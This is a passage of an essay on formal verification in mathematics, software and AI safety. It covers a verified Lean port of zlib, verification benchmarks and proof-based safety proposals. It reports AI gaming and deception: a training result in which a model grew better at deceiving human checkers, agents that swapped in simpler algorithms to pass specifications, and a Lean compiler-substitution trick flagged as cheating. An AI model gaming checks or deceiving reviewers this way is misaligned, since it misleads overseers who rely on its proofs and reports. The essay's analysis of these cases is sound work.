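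The researchers then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As the model's training continued, people became more accurate at checking its helpful solutions, even though only another model had judged them during training. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the training also produced a model better at deceiving people.

A model trained to be both correct and checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained only for correct answers. But people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they judged the second model's solutions.

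Much of this loss may be avoidable in mathematics. One system can search for a proof without making it readable, Lean can check it, and another system can then write the explanation. The explanation doesn't have to convince anyone that the theorem is true, so it can focus on clarity. Rubinstein's guide already uses this division of labour. The weakness of this approach is that Lean does not check the explanation.

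It is also uncertain how far results on school word problems apply to research mathematics. A person can check the solution to a word problem in a minute, and there is usually little to understand beyond the individual steps. Nobody has shown that the same training would help a mathematician understand the idea behind a proof of thousands of lines.

### Some theorems have no short proof

Even a perfect shortener could not make every proof short. Take a formal system that can express arithmetic, and suppose that some formula limited how long proofs have to be. For example, suppose that every theorem with n symbols had a proof with at most 2ⁿ symbols. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable:

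1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate the limit.
2. List every text up to that length. There are finitely many.
3. Check each one. If none is a proof of the statement, it has no proof.

In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If a program could calculate a limit on proof length from the length of a theorem, it could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that limit. No program can decide this for every statement, so for any limit a program can calculate, however fast it grows, some theorems have only longer proofs. Stronger axioms may shorten the proofs of some of these theorems, but the same argument applies to the stronger system.

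We can't tell from the argument which theorems these are. The result about colouring Pythagorean triples, whose recorded proof takes up about 200 terabytes, might be an example for practical purposes, or it might have a short proof that nobody has found. If a theorem already has a proof, a program could in principle find the shortest one by checking every shorter text. In practice there are far too many texts to check. With 100 symbols, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 2,000 symbols, which is about a page. So nobody can tell by exhaustive search whether the 76,000 lines that now prove the Riemann Hypothesis are close to the minimum, or whether some proof would fit into a lecture.

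## What is formal verification worth for software and AI systems if people cannot read the proofs?

A mathematician loses something when a correct proof is unreadable, but most software users would never read the proof anyway. Someone who compresses a file wants it back intact and doesn't care why the program works. Formally verifying a program means proving that it meets a specification, a formal statement of what the program has to do. A kernel can check the proof, so the result is worth about as much as the specification.

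### A verified version of zlib

zlib is a widely used library, written in C, for compressing and decompressing data. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean, had an AI agent convert it to Lean with minimal guidance. The agent was Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, according to Leo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). De Moura is Lean's chief architect. Claude wrote a readable version in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. In February it was still working on a faster version and a proof that this matches the readable one.

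With shortened names, the main theorem is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

In plain words, if you compress any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (about a gigabyte) at any compression level, decompressing the result will succeed and return exactly the original data. Testing could never establish this, because there are 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 bytes, a number with 241 digits.

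Claude chose the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not for any reason related to compression. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. In a version that Lean's developers (2026) showed in June, the caller sets a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

The theorem leaves out a lot:

- It does not require any compression. Two programs that simply copy their input would satisfy it.
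- It covers only data that this compressor produced. Damaged files, malicious files and files from other compressors fall outside it.
- It puts no limit on the time or memory that the programs use.
- It is about the Lean version, so it does nothing for programs that still use the C library.
- It assumes that the compiler, the supporting code and the computer work correctly.

The tests and the project's other proofs fill some of these gaps. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how kirancodes looked for what remained by having another Claude agent attack the Lean code, after removing all theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs on altered inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the application code. It did find the bug in Lean's memory management described earlier,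 and another in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file that gives the size of its contents as several exabytes makes the program try to allocate that much memory and crash.

This is a good record for a compression library. The release notes for zlib, the C version (*A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*), list a function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. But some of the credit belongs to Lean as a programming language, because ordinary Lean code cannot write past the end of an array, even if no one has proved a theorem about it.

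Compilation matters more for software than for mathematics, because users run the compiled program. Trail of Bits built its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled version, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A proof about the logical definition does not cover the cases where the compiled version differs.

### How often do machines succeed?

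Most tests of machine-written verified code supply a specification and ask for a program and a proof that the program meets it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 12,000 specifications in three verification languages, Lean, Dafny and Verus. The last two use automatic solvers to fill in much of the proof.

CLEVER, an older set of 161 Lean tasks, is more demanding because the AI also has to write the specification from a description in ordinary language and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three newer AI systems on CLEVER. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 whole software projects with an average of 63 specifications each.

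| Test | Date | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, single tasks | September 2025 | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| CLEVER, original test | 2025 | 1 of 161 tasks |
| CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues | May 2026 | 59 of 161 tasks; 96.2% of those with sound premises |
| Vero, whole projects | August 2026 | 27 of 43 projects; 87.3% of specifications |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a single trend, but the two CLEVER results show rapid progress. Some other figures need careful interpretation. Bursuc and colleagues report that models' success rate at completing proofs for existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% counts every program that at least one of several models solved. The best single model reached about 89%.

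In Vero, the best agent failed to prove 12.7% of the specifications and left 16 projects unfinished. If those failures had been random, it would have finished almost no projects, since the chance of proving 63 specifications in a row would be about one in 5,000. Instead, the failures clustered, often around a shared fact about the whole project that the agent had not discovered. Ye and colleagues count a project as solved only if every specification is proved, because the program may violate any that remain unproved. Each agent had 90 minutes, and some of the weaker ones were still writing proofs when time ran out.

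The choice of program affects how hard the proof is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, give the example of finding the largest number in a list. One program compares the first number with the largest of the rest, and a proof by induction can follow the same steps. Another goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. To verify the second program, an AI has to prove a more general statement, about a search that can start with any number as the largest so far. In the paper's tests, models solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks when they planned the program and proof together than when they used the better of two ordinary methods.

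### A specification gets exactly what it asks for

If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

People make such mistakes often. Sosso and colleagues found that the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of CLEVER's 161 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. That is about half the tasks, a much higher error rate than audits of formal mathematics have found, though CLEVER's specifications describe small programming exercises.

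Even a correct specification may omit something people take for granted, such as efficiency. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list of a billion with about 30 comparisons, by repeatedly halving the list. Checking the entries one by one may take a billion comparisons, but Li and colleagues point out that this program is easier to verify. In five cases, Ye and colleagues saw agents replace an algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents then proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original algorithms. The simpler programs met their specifications, which did not require efficiency.

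De Moura is right that a proof "cannot be gamed", since it covers every input, but an agent can still game the task. In Vero, the grader rejected the best agent's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the agent failed to satisfy. One trick the grader checks for uses a Lean setting that makes the compiler substitute a different function for the one in the proof, so the kernel would accept a proof about code that doesn't run.

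Vero also lets agents prove that a specification is impossible to meet, or that several contradict one another. If one specification gives new bank accounts a balance of 0 and another gives them 10, a program can meet either one but not both. These proofs helped Ye and colleagues correct mistakes that human reviewers had missed. They would not expose the faulty sorting specification, because a program can easily meet that specification.

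De Moura's remedy is to use a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. For a talk in March 2026, he wrote a three-line function that applies an operation to every item in a tree. He then asked an AI for a version that could handle very deep trees without running out of working space, and for a proof that the two versions always give the same result. The AI wrote 70 lines, and people can learn what they compute by reading his three.

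Amazon uses a similar method for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. De Moura reports that the Lean model of Cedar is about a tenth the size of the production code, which is written in Rust. One theorem about the model is that it denies any request that a rule forbids. The theorem does not directly cover the Rust code, so Amazon runs about 100 million random tests a night to compare the code with the model. This is weaker than a full proof, but people can read the model and the theorems, and the tests check the code that customers use.

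### Making AI systems safe by proof

*Provably safe systems* (Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proof to control advanced AI. People may never understand how a very capable AI works, but they could require it to supply a proof that whatever it builds meets their specification. A simple program would check the proof. Even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something that the axioms of a consistent system rule out, so people would not have to trust the AI.

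David Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro among them, developed a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification of which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

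In an invented example, an AI controls the drain of a water tank that holds 100 litres. In the world model, at most 3 litres a minute flow in and an open drain lets out 4 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The engineers add a switch that opens the drain whenever the level is 90 litres or more, whatever the AI commands.

1. If the level is below 90, it will be below 93 a minute later.
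2. If it is between 90 and 93, the drain is open, so the level falls by at least 1 litre in the next minute.
3. A tank that starts below 93 litres therefore never reaches 93.

The proof relies only on the switch, so the AI could be a neural network that nobody understands. This is the most attractive feature of the approach, because it is often much easier to verify a limit on what an AI can do than to verify the AI itself.

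In 2026 the approach is still far from covering general AI systems. Dalrymple designed a £59 million programme that Britain's research agency ARIA launched in 2024, but nobody has published a proof of this kind that a frontier AI model is safe in the outside world. The approach's supporters have done their most concrete recent work on ordinary software. Tegmark co-authored the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues. According to de Moura, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is working with Signal and Lean's developers to verify Signal's messaging protocol and the code that implements it. Secure software would help contain an AI, but it would not show that the AI's actions are harmless.

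### What critics say, and the replies

Andrew Dickson argues in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that people can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of what an AI will do. In the tank example, if a storm brings in 6 litres a minute, the level rises by 2 litres a minute even with the drain open, and a tank at 90 litres overflows within six minutes. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because its world model is wrong.

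Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow for uncertainty. The tank's model already covers every inflow from 0 to 3 litres a minute, and the engineers could raise that limit and fit a bigger drain. They could also add a gauge that closes the inlet when the inflow exceeds 3 litres a minute. These precautions make sense for dangers that somebody has thought to measure. But for an AI that deals with millions of people, a model broad enough to cover everything that might happen could make it impossible to prove any useful action safe.

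Another objection is that "harm" is hard to define formally. Overflow is easy to specify, but the controller would still meet its specification if the drain flooded a neighbour's cellar. In 2016, Sanjit Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, listed specification among the main obstacles to verified AI. Nobody has a formula that separates pictures of pedestrians from other pictures, let alone harmful advice from helpful advice.

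Supporters answer that people can start with narrow tasks and particular harms, for which engineers already have standards. De Moura adds that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values, and that writing it down lets people inspect those values even though it doesn't settle disagreements about them. The supporters' answer is convincing for a water tank or a power grid, but much weaker for a general assistant, which can cause harm in ways that no engineering standard covers.

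The world model may also be unreadable. Developers would probably train a neural network to predict weather or human behaviour. A proof would then hold only relative to predictions that nobody could inspect, and the network might never predict a storm that brings 6 litres a minute. Accurate past predictions would offer limited reassurance, since a network can predict orbits almost perfectly without yielding a consistent law of force.

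AI systems could write world models as equations or short programs, so that experts could check each part and compare it with data. Scientists already build and check large collaborative models this way. This approach may work wherever readable models predict well enough. If only an unreadable model predicts well enough, people must either accept a less capable AI or give up having a guarantee they can understand.

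### Proofs about the network itself

A switch is enough for a tank, but in other tasks a simple limit would rule out most of the useful actions, so people would have to prove something about the network. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), with small transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a list. In the main experiment, each list had four numbers from 0 to 63. They wanted to prove that a network was right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

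A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible list, which requires no understanding of how the network works. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, lists of four numbers, and on average the networks were right on more than 99.9% of them. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ lists.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks worked. A network gives each number in the list a weight and adds up the weighted contributions to get its answer. Larger numbers generally get higher weights. Apart from small effects of position, a number's weight depends only on the number itself and the last number in the list. There are just 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, so a proof can calculate the weights once and reuse them.

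Suppose the largest number is 50 and the last one is 31. The two remaining numbers can each take 51 values, giving 2,601 combinations. Because the contributions add up, no combination can mislead the network more than two copies of the most misleading number can, so the proof has to try only 51 values. Over all lists, this reduces the work from about 64⁴ cases to about 64³, or 262,144. The resulting lower bound on accuracy averaged about 98%. It is below the true accuracy because the proof may count a whole group of lists as errors when the network gets many of them right.

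Even shorter proofs replace some individual weights with a general pattern, such as "the weight rises steadily with the number". These proofs gave an average bound of about 83% at best. The pattern does not fit exactly, so the proof must assume that the leftover errors all push in the wrong direction. If there are 100 errors, each between −0.1 and 0.1, the worst possible total is 10, but random errors would typically total only about 0.6.

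Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations led to better bounds. Such a proof is therefore also a strict test of an explanation. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied this test to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Earlier explanations of such networks had seemed plausible but gave no useful bound. The explanation by Wu and colleagues gave a bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and the proof ran about three times as fast as brute force.

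A threefold gain would help little with a language model. GPT-2, a small one from 2019, can read 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible inputs has more than 4,800 digits. A proof would have to rely almost entirely on understanding the network. But a larger network has more layers, and errors left over from one layer feed into the next, so worst-case assumptions can quickly make the bound useless. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge.

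People might not need to understand the explanation. An AI could find the structure in a network and write the proof, and a checker could confirm it. Someone would still have to decide what to prove. These experiments were possible only because "the largest number in the list" has an exact definition.

### Can people supervise machines by reading statements?

In *Asking the Right Question* (2026), Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, argues that people can check machine-invented formal results. Language models write faster than anyone can read, so people who try to check everything end up skimming. With a formal proof, a person has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a long proof. He thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be formalized this way.

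Miranda acknowledges that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that shallow reading remains a danger. He doesn't think this undermines his proposal, because checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof. The zlib theorem supports his argument, since a programmer can read the theorem in a minute and list what it omits without looking at the proof.

His argument depends on the statement being short, but some software specifications are long. Verifying a compiler for Amazon's Trainium AI chip requires a formal description of every instruction the chip can execute. According to de Moura, there are several hundred instructions, and the description changes several times a week. People could read it once, but they would have to keep rereading the parts that changed.

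A person can judge a short statement regardless of who drafted it, so the view that the gain disappears if a machine also writes the statement or the world model goes too far for short statements. In his March talk, de Moura expected AI to draft specifications but left it to people to read them and confirm "this is what I meant".

That job cannot be left to another machine, even a capable one, because ordinary descriptions often have several reasonable meanings. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for up to four readings of each CLEVER task that it had not yet matched. The reference specification was sound in 24 of these tasks, but Claude produced a matching reading for only nine of them. Most of the other mismatches arose because Claude had made a different choice about, for example, what the program should do with unusual input, not because of a mistake in logic. Only the person who wanted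 the program could say which choice was right.

Formal verification adds little when the statement being proved relies on machine-made definitions or a world model that people cannot read. If an AI proves that its plan is "safe", but "safe" depends on 100,000 lines of the AI's own definitions, a person who approves the top-level statement is just trusting the AI. Testing the definitions and checking that they have familiar consequences can help, as with machine-made mathematics. But an operator who approves a plan has to live with the result, while a mathematician can choose not to use a doubtful theorem.

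### Which uses survive

Verification is still valuable when people can state what they need and the machine supplies only the rest. The best case is replacing a slow program with a fast equivalent. General properties, such as never writing outside a buffer, also work well because people can write them once, examine them carefully and reuse them for thousands of programs. Verified parts can also be combined without anyone reading their proofs, as long as each part guarantees what the next one assumes. Controllers like the one for the tank keep their guarantee too, but only while conditions stay within a model that engineers understand.

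An unreadable proof cannot certify that a general AI is harmless. Nobody has formally specified harm, and the proof would rely on a model of the world that probably nobody could check. Proofs about the accuracy of neural networks are possible in principle, but so far they exist only for tiny networks with exactly defined tasks.

People also lose a way to find wrong assumptions when they stop writing proofs themselves. De Moura points out that a wrong assumption leads to a step that nobody can prove, which forces the designer to think again. If an AI gets past that step by adding an assumption, as Claude did with the one-gigabyte limit, the designer learns of it only by reading the theorem.
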